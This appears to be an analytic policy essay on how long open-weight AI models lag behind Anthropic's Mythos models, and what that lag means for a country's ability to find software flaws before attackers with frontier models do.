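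The gap keeps reopening. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out. Meanwhile, Fable 5.2 had raised the top score on Raschka's index to 368, against Kimi's 337.

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the versions were 63 and 84 days apart. At that rate, a country relying on open-weight models that are six to seven months behind would usually be two or three versions behind the newest Mythos. Any one model loses its advantage within months, but the country stays behind for as long as the lab keeps improving its models.

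How much a country loses by having only older models depends on whether newer models find flaws that older ones missed. Results from Firefox suggest that they do. Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws in the browser after Opus 4.6 had already searched it, though Mozilla's methods had improved in between. A country that is always two versions behind would keep discovering flaws in systems it had thought were clean, and it might learn of them from an attacker.

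The danger also depends on who the attacker is. Criminals who use open-weight models are about as far behind as the country is, so the danger comes from attackers with the newest models. These include the NSA, possibly the intelligence services of states that have built comparable systems, and anyone who steals an approved user's login. A small European country probably has little reason to fear that the NSA will attack its power grid, but it may worry more that the NSA will steal its diplomatic secrets.

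Mozilla's experience also offers the best reason to think the gap will matter less in time. Software contains a limited number of flaws, and Mozilla believes that defenders who remove them faster than they add new ones can "win, decisively". If so, the tenth version of Mythos would find little in Firefox that the ninth had missed, and a country without it would lose little. That may happen first for Firefox, whose full-time security team had early access to the best models. Hospital software with a handful of maintainers will take much longer, and being two versions behind will do more harm there.

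For a government negotiating now, one-off access to a named model is worth much less than a promise of each new version soon after it launches. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 nine days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.
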